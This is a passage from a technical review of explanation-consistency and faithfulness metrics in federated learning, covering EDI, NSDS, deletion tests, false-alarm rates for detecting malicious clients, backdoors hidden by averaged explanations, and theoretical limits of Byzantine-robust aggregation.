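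EDI = (1/KC) Σᵢ Σ_c JSD(Eᵢ,c , R_c)

Here K is the number of clients, C is the number of classes, Eᵢ,c is client i's average explanation for class c, and R_c is the reference for that class. EDI has the same range as Jensen–Shannon divergence.

An EDI score is a distance to a reference, and Wasif and colleagues use different references for different systems. For clients that explain their models independently, the reference is the plain average of the clients' summaries. For xFedAlign, it is the shared explanation that training pushes clients towards.

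The score also depends on the choice of reference. If A and B were the only clients, and their explanations above were their averages for one class, the EDI against their mean would be about 0.008. The divergence between A and B is almost four times as large, because each client's explanation is closer to the mean than to the other client's.

Averaging can hide an outlier. If seven of eight clients match the reference exactly and the eighth has a divergence of 0.40, the EDI for that class is 0.05, the same as if all eight had a divergence of 0.05. However, an average is compatible with secure aggregation. The server could send out the reference, and each client could calculate its own divergence and submit it to the secure sum.

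### FedXChain's divergence score

Atmoko, Pramono and colleagues (2026), in *FedXChain*, give each client a separate score, the Node-Specific Divergence Score (NSDS). FedXChain is a federated system that logs its aggregation decisions on a blockchain, a record designed to make later changes detectable. Each client computes SHAP values for its own model on its own data. To turn these values into a distribution, the system takes their absolute values, adds 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid zeros, and divides by the total. The score is then

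NSDSᵢ = KL(Pᵢ‖P_ref)

where Pᵢ is client i's distribution and P_ref is an average of all the clients' distributions, weighted by how much the system trusts each client.

KL divergence generally has no upper limit, but it does here because the reference includes the client's own explanation. With ten equally trusted clients, each client's explanation makes up a tenth of the reference, so a feature's share at one client can be at most ten times its share in the reference. The score therefore can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30.

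Atmoko and colleagues tested the system with ten clients on 569 breast tissue samples. The average score was 0.193 for random forests, 0.375 for neural networks and 0.577 for logistic regression. On synthetic data, logistic regression scored 1.235, more than half the maximum for equally trusted clients. Each client explains its own model on its own data, so the score alone can't show whether a difference comes from the models or from the patients.

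The score also affects training. A client's trust score, Tᵢ, is typically

Tᵢ = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × e^(−NSDSᵢ) + 0.2 × stability

where accuracy is the client's validation accuracy and stability describes how steady its metrics are from round to round. Its weight in the shared model is proportional to Tᵢ(1 − λ·NSDSᵢ), where λ sets the penalty for divergence. Atmoko and colleagues write that this doesn't unfairly penalise clients with unusual data. But a high NSDS reduces a client's weight twice, through Tᵢ and through the second factor, even if its explanation is right for its own patients. With λ above 0.81, a client with the average score on the synthetic data would get a negative weight.

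The server needs each client's distribution to compute these scores, which conflicts with secure aggregation. FedXChain masks the SHAP values, but in its published training algorithm each client sends the mask along with the masked values, so the server can subtract the mask to recover the client's explanation.

### Faithfulness tests

Studies often report faithfulness scores alongside consistency scores. A consistency score compares two explanations, while a faithfulness score compares one explanation with its model's behaviour.

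In a deletion test, the software removes the most important features first and records the model's confidence after each step. If p₀ is the original confidence and p_t the confidence after step t, the score is the average over the curve:

deletion AUC = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_T) / (T + 1)

A lower deletion score is better, because confidence should fall quickly if the removed features mattered. An insertion test starts with an input that contains little or no information and restores the most important features first. It uses the same average, but a higher score is better. Both scores run from 0 to 1 when confidence is measured as a probability. *FedXCrop* changed 2% of the image at each step and replaced deleted pixels with the average colour.

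AOPC, the measure in the deepfake study, is the average fall in confidence:

AOPC = (1/T) Σ (p₀ − p_t), for t = 1 to T

AOPC runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For example, if confidence starts at 0.9 and three masking steps reduce it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the deletion AUC is 0.45 and the AOPC is 0.60. Both scores summarise the same curve, but AOPC measures the drop from the starting confidence. A model that was never confident will therefore get a low deletion AUC whatever the explanation, while its AOPC will stay near zero if masking changes little.

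Deletion and insertion can rank explanation methods differently for the same model. For the centralised crop model, SmoothGrad did better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.294 compared with 0.393) but worse on insertion (0.759 compared with 0.783).

Neither consistency nor faithfulness guarantees the other. If every client's software highlighted the centre of every image, the heatmaps would match perfectly but reveal nothing about any model. Two client models may also use different evidence, in which case faithful explanations of them would differ. In the deepfake study, the overlap with the centralised heatmaps hardly changed as α fell from 1.0 to 0.3, while AOPC, a measure of faithfulness, fell by more than two-thirds.

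Some studies also check whether an explanation highlights what an expert would expect. In *FedXCrop*, the leaf covered about 60% of the average image and received 76% to 78% of the Grad-CAM attribution. Diseased tissue covered about 16% and received 20% to 22%. A low share doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful, because the model may be using the background.

### What each measure needs and ignores

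| Measure | What it compares | What it needs from clients | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | Direction of the top k features | Their top features and signs for the same input | Size, and all other features |
| Top-k overlap, IoU | Membership of the top k | Their top features for the same input | Signs, order within the list, and size |
| Rank correlation | Order of all features | A full ranking for the same input | Size, and signs if the ranking uses absolute values |
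| Frobenius norm | Attributions over many inputs | Every attribution for the same inputs | Which inputs and features differ |
| Structural similarity | Local patterns in two heatmaps | Full heatmaps of the same image | Signs, if the heatmap shows only positive evidence |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Shares of total attribution | A share for every feature | Signs and the total size of the attributions |
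| EDI | Clients' class averages and a reference | One distribution per class, or each client's own divergence | Signs, individual patients, and which client differs |
| NSDS | One client's average and a trust-weighted reference | An identifiable distribution from each client | Signs, individual patients, and why the client differs |
| Deletion, insertion, AOPC | An explanation and its model's behaviour | Only a score, if clients run the test themselves | Whether clients agree |

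## How far can consistency scores be trusted?

A consistency score can be perfect even when two clients' explanations contradict each other, and it can be poor even when their models are identical. The easiest way to find such failures is to test each score on cases where the right answer is known.

### Opposite explanations, perfect score

Suppose client A attributes +15 points of a patient's risk to furosemide, +11 to low blood pressure and −2 to creatinine. Client B's attributions are −15, −11 and +2. The two clients disagree about the direction of every effect. But EDI and FedXChain's NSDS ignore signs, so each client's shares are 54%, 39% and 7%, and both scores are zero.

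This is easy to fix by giving each feature two entries, one for positive and one for negative contributions. A and B then have no entries in common, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence rises to the maximum of 0.693, but each client has to send twice as many numbers.

### Different references

Each system measures EDI against its own reference. In the four-feature example from the previous section, switching the reference from the clients' mean to client A's explanation would raise EDI from 0.008 to 0.015, even though neither explanation would change.

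This makes published comparisons hard to interpret. On handwritten digits with IID data, Wasif and colleagues report an EDI of 0.020 for clients that explain their models independently and 0.077 for a system in which the server averages the clients' attributions. Both systems use the same explanation method, and both references are unweighted averages over clients. The gap may arise because the formula for the second reference keeps the signs, so positive and negative contributions can cancel out. The gap therefore doesn't show that averaging on the server makes clients disagree nearly four times as much.

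The problem is worse for xFedAlign because its training penalises the same divergence that EDI measures, so a low EDI is evidence that the training reached its target. Its explanations also describe surrogates, small models that clients train to imitate the main model, rather than the main model itself, which makes the predictions.

EDI also depends heavily on the settings. On the digits, raising the strength of the alignment penalty from 0 to 0.4 reduced EDI from 0.093 to 0.079. Adding a little random noise to the clients' summaries to protect privacy reduced it from 0.133 to 0.082, almost four times as large a drop. Training the surrogates for four passes instead of one raised it from 0.084 to 0.116. None of these changes moved the deletion or insertion scores by more than 0.004.

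A fairer comparison between systems would use the average divergence between pairs of clients, which needs no reference. Where secure aggregation prevents this, the server could at least use one fixed reference for every system.

### One client in a hundred

EDI hides an outlier more easily in a larger federation. If 99 of 100 clients match the reference and the other has the maximum divergence, EDI is 0.007. (If the reference is the clients' mean, the outlier shifts it slightly and EDI is 0.010.) A client that differs on only one of ten classes would add about 0.0007. For comparison, when clients explained their models independently, EDI on the digits with skewed data had a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs.

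Wasif and colleagues also tested EDI against malicious clients that tampered with their explanations to exaggerate chosen pixels. With 20% of clients malicious, about 49 of the 128 most important pixels changed in each of the four systems they compared with xFedAlign, but EDI rose by only 0.004 to 0.006. An operator would probably miss a rise that small because they would have no untampered copy of the federation to compare with.

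Reporting the largest client divergence alongside the mean would reveal a single outlier. Under secure aggregation the server can't see the largest value, but each client could submit a 1 if its divergence exceeds an agreed limit and a 0 otherwise.

### Scores that depend on size and units

The Frobenius norm depends on the size of the test set and the units of the prediction, and it can be the same for many small errors as for one large error. The norm of 19.5 on the snail data could mean that each of the 2,926 attributions is off by about 0.4 rings, or that one is off by 19.5 rings and the rest are correct.

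On a dataset of rice grains, *Consistent Post-Hoc Explainability in Federated Learning through Federated Fuzzy Clustering* reports a norm of 0.2 for the same comparison between 50 centres and the full training set. This can't be compared directly with the 19.5 for the snail model, because the rice model outputs a probability and the snail model outputs a number of rings. Per attribution, the rice error is about 0.4 percentage points. Whether that matters depends on how large the attributions are, so studies should also report their typical size.

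### Consistency without content

An explainer that ignores its input can be perfectly consistent, and formal requirements may not rule it out. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that a heatmap with the same value at every pixel can satisfy several of the axioms proposed for explanations.

They also tested an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using the model. It was among the two best of the five methods in one version of the deletion test, which removes the least relevant pixels first. If every client used an edge detector, their heatmaps of an image would be identical even if one client's model contained a backdoor.

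A milder case is a baseline in the experiments by Wasif and colleagues. It uses an interpretable model whose weights for a class serve as the explanation, so every image of that class gets the same one. With 128 clients, its EDI was 0.0005, compared with 0.024 for clients that explained their models independently, which makes it almost fifty times as consistent by this measure. But its insertion score was worse, at 0.49 compared with 0.71. Its deletion score was slightly better, and the insertion gap doesn't come only from the explanations, because the two systems use different models. Even so, EDI is a poor basis for choosing between them.

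### How much disagreement is noise?

Explanations contain random error because SHAP usually samples the combinations of features it tests, clients have limited records, and training the same model twice gives different weights. These errors tend to cancel out in a signed average, but not in a divergence or a distance. Those measures can't be negative, so noise always appears as disagreement.

For example, suppose two clients have identical models, and the true attribution is split evenly between furosemide and creatinine. Each client estimates the split from 25 patients, with a typical error of 10 points. If client A gets 60/40 and client B gets 40/60, the divergence is 0.020. With 100 patients each, the errors halve to 5 points and the divergence falls to 0.005. Small hospitals will therefore tend to look unusual because their estimates come from fewer patients.

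A client can estimate this noise from its own data by randomly splitting its records for a class into two halves, averaging the explanations in each half, and calculating the divergence between the two averages. Because each half has only half the records, the result is about twice the noise expected between two clients of this size. If the divergence between two such clients is no larger than the expected noise, noise is enough to account for it.

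To find out whether uneven data caused a gap, a researcher also needs to know how much models differ without it:

1. Explain the same input several times with the same model and new random samples. This gives the noise of the explanation method.
2. Train the federation again on the same client data with new random seeds. This gives the noise of training.
3. Shuffle the records among the clients, keep each client's total the same, and train again. This gives the disagreement to expect with IID data.
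4. Repeat the shuffle and compare the real score with the whole range. If the real score is higher than all of 19 shuffled scores, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 20.

A working federation can do the first two steps, although retraining takes a lot of computation. It can't shuffle private records, so it would have to get the IID baseline from a simulation on similar public data.

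Experiments by Wasif and colleagues show how much this baseline matters. The table gives the EDI for clients that explain their models independently, with standard errors calculated from the reported variation over five runs.

| Dataset | IID | α = 0.1 | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.020 | 0.110 | +0.090 (0.003) |
| Film reviews | 0.045 | 0.129 | +0.084 (0.005) |
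| German credit | 0.011 | 0.072 | +0.061 (0.002) |
| Census income | 0.003 | 0.059 | +0.056 (0.002) |
| Alzheimer's brain scans | 0.017 | 0.048 | +0.031 (0.002) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 0.028 | +0.003 (0.002) |
| Card fraud | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.005 (0.001) |
| News articles | 0.302 | 0.263 | −0.039 (0.007) |

The news clients disagreed the most on skewed data, but they disagreed even more when their data were evenly mixed, so their high score isn't good evidence of damage from skew. The census clients are a far better example, because their score, though much lower, rose when the data were skewed. Part of that rise could still be estimation noise, since a skewed split leaves some clients with very few examples of a class.

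Overlap scores need a different baseline, the agreement between two random rankings. Two random lists of the top k out of M features share a fraction k/M of their features on average. This is 0.25 for the top five of twenty features but 0.71 for the top five of seven, which looks like good agreement.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline. It tests explanations on a "Rashomon set", a group of models that perform about equally well on the same data. On California house prices, SHAP's rank-based faithfulness score was between 0.58 and 0.66 across the models, while random attributions scored about zero. The explanations therefore clearly contained information about the models. But AOPC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across the same models, so a study that trains one federated and one centralised model could find a gap of that size even if federation had no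 effect.

### Different methods, same model

Clients that use different explanation software can disagree even if everything else is the same. Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six explanation methods on tabular, text and image data. They ran the sampling-based methods until the results settled, or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

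One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negative rank correlations for some defendants. Among the four gradient-based methods, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. If one hospital sent a server plain gradients and another sent integrated gradients, this disagreement could easily look like a difference between their models.

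Agreement was lower on a credit dataset with 20 features, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that the larger number of features may be one reason. Chance alone would produce some of this difference, because two random rankings of seven features put the same feature in a given position one time in seven, compared with one time in 20 for rankings of 20 features. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, which fits their suggestion that complex models are harder to explain consistently.

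Developers can train this disagreement away. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explainers as a setting the developer controls during training. After such training, agreement between two methods is no longer independent evidence that either is faithful.

### Do faithfulness metrics agree with each other?

Faithfulness tests are the obvious addition if consistency can't establish that an explanation is right, but they have problems too.

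Tomsett and colleagues used several scores to compare four explanation methods and an edge detector on one image classifier, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Gradient × input scored best when they removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, but SHAP scored best when they used random colours instead. Removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking.

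The rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures this consistency, is 1 if a metric ranks the methods identically for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. An average score over a test set is therefore a poor guide to which explanation to trust for a particular image.

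For SHAP heatmaps, the scores from the two deletion orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. This means that heatmaps rated well under one order tended to be rated badly under the other, because a high score is good when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and bad when the least relevant are deleted first. A likely reason for the correlation is that both scores partly measure how easily the model loses confidence in an image, whatever the heatmap shows. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested only one model and that their results show what can go wrong, not how often it does.

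Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) developed a more systematic test of the metrics in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. A good metric's score should barely change when a little noise is added to the image or the model's weights, but should get worse when the noise is strong enough to change the prediction. They tested ten metrics on four image datasets and combined the results into one score from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.70.

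These scores understate how good the metrics are. One of the four components is an average p-value, which is meant to be high when minor noise has no effect. But when there is no effect, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, so even an excellent metric would usually score only about 0.5 on this component, as most of the ten metrics did.

The separate components are more informative. Faithfulness Correlation compares attributions with the change in the prediction when features are removed. When it was used to rank three explanation methods before and after minor noise was added, a method kept its rank in only 33% to 34% of cases, which is what random rankings would give. With Pixel-Flipping, a deletion test, a method kept its rank in 71% to 72% of cases.

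The result for Max-Sensitivity is the most relevant to consistency scores, because this metric also rewards explanations that stay the same when the input changes slightly. After severe disruption, it rated the explanations as worse in only 2.3% of cases in one test and 45% in the other. Guessing would give 50%. A model that has stopped responding to its input can produce very stable explanations, which a stability score will rate highly. Hedström and colleagues warn that a metric can pass their tests and still not measure what it is supposed to.

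Newer work has found the same kind of disagreement. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics on models that interpret documents and found that two faithfulness metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the others. Two other metrics each gave similar rankings when masking 20%, 40% or 60% of the input, but variants of one metric can share the same flaw. *Position* (2026) cites a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, with 7,560 combinations, in which conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. *Position* concludes that any claim about stability should name the explanation method as well as the model.

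### Why some of the conflict is legitimate

Better measurement won't remove all of this disagreement, because the metrics partly test different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which measures how well the selected features preserve the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls without them.

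Explanations can conflict. Suppose a model adds 60 percentage points to a patient's risk if creatinine, blood pressure or both are abnormal, and another 30 if the patient takes furosemide. A patient with all three has a risk of 90%, but one explanation lists creatinine and another lists furosemide.

| | Risk with only this feature | Risk without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 60% | 90% |
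| Furosemide | 30% | 60% |

Creatinine is the better explanation by sufficiency because it preserves more of the prediction. Furosemide is better by comprehensiveness because removing creatinine changes nothing while the blood pressure is still abnormal. If two clients' explanations name different features for this patient, both could therefore be good explanations under different measures.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that anyone who uses a metric must justify it by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices US lenders must send rejected applicants, which list the main reasons for the decision. The legal setting justifies some choices in a bank's proposed procedure but leaves others open.

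*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys, found that few metrics came with an analysis of their sensitivity or stability when first proposed, and that researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret conflicts between metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but it helps little if the metrics share a weakness.

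### Which score for which purpose?

| Purpose | Suitable score | Baseline or control |
|---|---|---|
| Check that doctors at two hospitals see the same reasons for a prediction | Sign agreement and top-k overlap | Overlap expected by chance, k/M |
| Measure the error from a substitute background dataset | Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of attributions, plus the largest single error | Typical size of the attributions, and the error from resampling the background |
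| Compare clients' heatmaps | Rank correlation, or structural similarity after rescaling | An edge detector, and a model with randomised weights |
| Track a federation's overall agreement over time | EDI with separate entries for positive and negative contributions, and a fixed reference | Split-half noise and repeated training runs |
| Look for one unusual client | Each client's own divergence, with the same explanation method and inputs | Split-half noise for a client of that size |
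| Compare two explanation systems | Average divergence between pairs of clients, plus a faithfulness test | The same systems with IID data |
| Check that an explanation reflects its model | At least two different faithfulness tests, and no consistency score | Random attributions |

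## How can disagreement mislead operators or hide a malicious client?

A consistency score can show an operator that one client's explanations differ from the rest, but not why. Suppose 100 hospitals share the kidney-injury model, and at one of them furosemide gets three times the attribution it gets anywhere else. Keeping that hospital in the federation may let an attacker continue, but excluding it may deprive the shared model of its best source of data on cardiac patients.

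### What could make one client look different

The hospital may have used unusual reference data, or the difference may be noise. Its patients may really be different, in which case its client model is right to rely more on furosemide. Or somebody may have tampered with the explanation or the model.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it | Can the server make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | The gap disappears when all clients use a common background | Yes, if it receives each client model and has some inputs to explain. Under secure aggregation, it depends on the clients' reports |
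| Noise | The gap is no larger than the gap between random halves of the client's own records, and it comes and goes between rounds | Partly. It can compare rounds, but only the client can split its records |
| Unusual but honest population | The gap remains, and the client model's predictions match outcomes that somebody independent has checked | No. This takes access to the hospital's records |
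| Tampering with the explanation | The reported explanation differs from one computed from the client's model with the same inputs and background | Yes, but not under secure aggregation |
| Tampering with the model | The explanation is accurate, but the model is wrong about certain inputs | Only if it has correctly labelled examples of those inputs |

The checks for reference data and noise take little effort and are worth doing first, but they can only rule out innocent causes. If the gap remains after both checks and the explanation is genuine, the models differ, and the operator has to decide whether the cause is unusual patients or a harmful model. The gap lasts from round to round in both cases. An explanation of the model can't show whether furosemide is really associated with kidney injury at that hospital, which is what distinguishes the two.

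An auditor could read the charts of 50 treated patients and compare their outcomes with the predictions. This might settle the question for ordinary patients, but it would probably miss a backdoor that affects only a few chosen inputs. A disagreement can also have both an innocent and a malicious cause. If an attacker takes over a hospital with unusual patients, an operator who traces the disagreement to those patients will probably stop looking for an attack.

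### How many alarms are false?

Suppose 5 of the 100 hospitals are malicious, and the operator flags every hospital with unusual explanations. If this check catches four of the five malicious hospitals and also flags 5% of the 95 honest ones, it produces 4.75 false alarms on average, and about 46% of its flags are correct.

Now suppose uneven data make honest clients' explanations more varied, so the check flags 20% of those clients. It still flags the four malicious clients, but it also flags 19 honest ones, so only 17% of the flags are correct. An operator who investigates a flag will usually find an honest hospital.

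A second check could help if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would leave an average of 3.2 malicious and 3.8 honest clients under suspicion, so 46% of the flags would again be correct. Repeating the first check a month later wouldn't produce independent errors, because an honest hospital's patients will be just as unusual then.

The rates in this example are invented, but real ones can be worse. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, tested seven existing detectors on 100 clients with CIFAR-10 images. These detectors mostly examine model updates, not explanations. With no malicious clients present, FLAME cleared only 57% of the clients, FLDetector cleared 65%, and the other five cleared between 78% and 100%.

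When 10 of the 100 clients carried out one type of attack, FLAME classified 62% of the clients correctly. Labeling every client honest would have been right for 90%. At best, FLAME caught all ten attackers and wrongly flagged 38 honest clients, so at most 21% of its flags were correct. FLDetector classified about 96% of the clients correctly in the same test, although it had done badly when there were no malicious clients. An operator therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate from one federation will hold in another.

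False alarms can also make the shared model worse. With no attackers present, a model trained with FLAME reached 72% accuracy, compared with 85% for plain FedAvg, although excluding clients may not explain the whole gap.

There are two reasons to treat these results with some caution. First, the paper's false-positive and false-negative columns appear to be swapped, because the reported accuracies add up only if they are exchanged. With 30 attackers, FLAME would then have flagged 28% of the honest clients, not 9%. Second, one version of Dou and colleagues' detector flags every client whose loss is above the median, which should be about half of them, yet they report that it cleared 94% of the clients when all were honest.

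### What practitioners do when explanations conflict

People who work with explanations are used to seeing them conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. These disagreements were between methods, not clients, but the same habits could easily carry over to a federation.

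In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions about criminal defendants. They asked each participant whether the two explanations disagreed and, if so, which one they would rely on. In 68% of the responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

Participants gave three main kinds of reasons for choosing an explanation. In 33% of cases, they considered one method inherently better, for example because of its theory or because its paper was newer. In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradient × input in 7%.

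These rules would be of little use for judging clients. A preference for KernelSHAP can't resolve a disagreement between two hospitals that both use it with different background datasets. An operator who relies on intuition will favour clients that look familiar, and so will tend to suspect honest hospitals with unusual patients and trust attackers who report ordinary explanations. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against. The interviewee would trust the prediction only with the first. This is a sensible test of a model, but a client that fakes its explanations could easily pass it.

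Krishna and colleagues also asked the participants about their own work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had encountered such disagreements. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as how easy a method was to implement or how well its software was documented. Five described no way to resolve a conflict, and two suggested a metric such as fidelity. A fidelity test could detect an explanation that doesn't match its model, but it wouldn't detect a harmful model whose explanation is faithful.

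One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and suspected that the underlying data were biased. An operator in a federation also needs to ask whether an explanation reveals a problem with the data. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, but some of the professionals in it resolved disagreements without looking for new evidence.

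### How averaging hides a backdoor

A model-level explanation can hide a backdoor even if every client reports honestly. Suppose a backdoor is active on 0.5% of inputs, and the feature that triggers it has an attribution of 0.9 on those inputs and zero on the rest. The feature's model-level average is then 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045. A harmless feature that shifts every prediction by 0.01 would rank higher.

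The average is also hard to measure. A sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about five affected ones, but by chance it could easily contain one or ten. The estimated average could therefore range from about 0.001 to 0.009.

An operator who published the maximum attribution alongside the average would have a reason to look closer, because the feature's maximum is 0.9. The 99th percentile would not help, because it would be zero when fewer than 1% of inputs are affected. A large maximum alone doesn't show that a client is malicious, since harmless features that matter to only a few patients also have large maximums.

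A breakdown by client may also help. If one client holds 1% of the data and has all the affected inputs, half of its inputs are affected and its own average is 0.45. With secure aggregation, the server would receive only the overall average of 0.0045. If the affected inputs are spread evenly across clients, every client's average is 0.0045 and the breakdown doesn't help.

An instance-level explanation could show the full 0.9, but only if somebody examines an affected input. An analyst who reads 100 randomly chosen explanations has a 39% chance of seeing at least one for an affected input, and would have to read 598 for a 95% chance. Both figures assume that the records contain affected inputs, which they won't if the attacker has chosen inputs that don't appear until the attack begins.

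Operators may miss a poisoned model even when they read the right explanation. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) found that visual explanations of clean and poisoned models' decisions looked nearly identical. They compared the explanations by eye, so a numerical comparison might have revealed differences they missed.

### When unusual becomes normal

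Variation among honest clients can also conceal an attacker. In the handwritten-digit experiment by Wasif and colleagues, clients' average divergence from the reference was 0.020 with IID data and 0.110 with skewed data. A malicious client with a divergence of 0.08 would be at four times the average with IID data but below the average with skewed data.

An operator can respond by raising the limit for suspicion, but avoiding many more false alarms this way means missing many more attackers. In the example where skew raises false alarms from 5% to 20%, the spread of honest clients' scores must have almost doubled if the scores follow a bell curve around the same average. If the operator raised the limit until only 5% of honest clients exceeded it again, the share of malicious clients caught would fall from 80% to 23%, or about one of the five, assuming their scores also follow a bell curve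 and haven't changed.

### Why the server may be unable to tell

Better detection can't always solve this problem, because an honest client with unusual data and a malicious client can send exactly the same thing. Researchers have analyzed this in detail for robust aggregation, which replaces FedAvg's average with a rule that a few extreme updates can't easily distort. It guards against clients that may send anything, whether from malice or malfunction, which researchers often call "Byzantine".

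Suppose the server knows that at most two of ten hospitals are malicious. Eight hospitals report data that favour a weight of 0 for furosemide, and two report data that favour a weight of 2. There are at least two possibilities:

- The two unusual hospitals are malicious. The eight honest ones agree, and the right shared weight is 0.
- The two unusual hospitals are honest, and two of the others are malicious but pretend to be ordinary. Of the eight honest hospitals, six favour 0 and two favour 2, so the right shared weight is 0.5.

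The server receives the same ten contributions in both cases. If it chooses 0.25, it is off by 0.25 in both cases, and any other choice is further off in one of them. In the second case, the attackers are among the hospitals that look normal, so excluding the unusual ones would remove only data from honest hospitals.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn this argument into a theorem. Let δ be the share of malicious clients, and let ζ² be a limit on how far honest clients' gradients are from their average, measured as a mean squared distance. (This is the quantity Γ from the discussion of client drift, restricted to honest clients with equal weights.) For any training algorithm, there are cases in which

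‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ c · δζ²

Here F is the honest clients' average loss, w is the model that the algorithm returns, and c is a constant. The gradient would be zero at the best model, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach it, however long it trains. If honest clients have identical data, ζ² is zero and this limit no longer applies.

The theorem holds even if the algorithm has access to every client's loss function. Explanations computed from the clients' models therefore can't remove the ambiguity in such cases, because they would be the same under both possibilities. The operator would need information from elsewhere, such as an audit or a set of trusted records.

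### How large is the unavoidable error?

The limit ζ² is too strict for many ordinary problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from linear regression in which one client's gradient is w and the other's is 0. The gap between them grows without limit as w grows, so no fixed ζ² covers it. They therefore let the differences grow with the gradient of the average loss:

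(1/h) Σ ‖∇Fₖ − ∇F‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F‖²

The sum runs over the h honest clients. G² limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where ∇F is zero, and B² limits how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point.

Without this growth (B = 0), the best algorithms can tolerate any malicious share below one half. Allouah and colleagues prove that the limit is really 1/(2 + B²), which is a third for B² = 1 and a quarter for B² = 2. Below that limit, an algorithm that must work for every such problem can't guarantee an error smaller than

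(1/8μ) × f / [n − (2 + B²)f] × G²

where f of the n clients are malicious and μ describes how sharply the loss curves. For 100 clients, the middle factor is:

| Malicious clients | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 6.00 |
| 25 | 0.50 | No guarantee possible |

With five malicious clients, the growth term hardly matters, and the unavoidable error is small unless G² is large. With 24, the growth term matters a great deal. These are worst cases, so real attacks may do less damage. In one of their own experiments, a robust algorithm trained successfully with three malicious clients out of ten, even though each honest client held only one distinct data point.

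Later work has confirmed the basic limit. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) shows that its error bounds under heterogeneity are tight, because small errors in each round can add up to a steady drift. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives a minimum error that rises with the share of attackers and the differences between honest clients. According to *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), the same differences make it fundamentally hard to protect users' privacy by adding noise.

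Operators also have to estimate how many clients are malicious, and false alarms could raise that estimate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that the worst-case error grows roughly as f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), where n is the number of clients, f is the number of real attackers, and f̂ is the number the server prepares for. With five real attackers among 100 clients, the factor multiplying G² is 0.06 if the server prepares for five. If the operator believes all 23 flags from the earlier example and prepares for 23 attackers, the factor rises to 0.32.

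### What robust rules do to honest minorities

Karimireddy and colleagues tested several robust rules on handwritten digits. Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, and the geometric median finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping limits how far any one update can pull the result.

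In the first experiment, all 20 clients were honest, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, the digits were balanced, but 5 of the 25 clients were malicious and sent updates indistinguishable from an honest client's.

| Accuracy | All honest, IID | All honest, skewed | Attackers, IID | Attackers, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
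| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

With skewed data, three of the four robust rules did much worse than a plain average even when nobody was attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that a model with less than 90% accuracy in these tests had learned only the two or three most common digits. The rules rely on there being a typical client, but no client is typical if each holds different classes. If half the clients hold the value +1 and half hold −1, the average is about 0, but the median can be +1 or −1.

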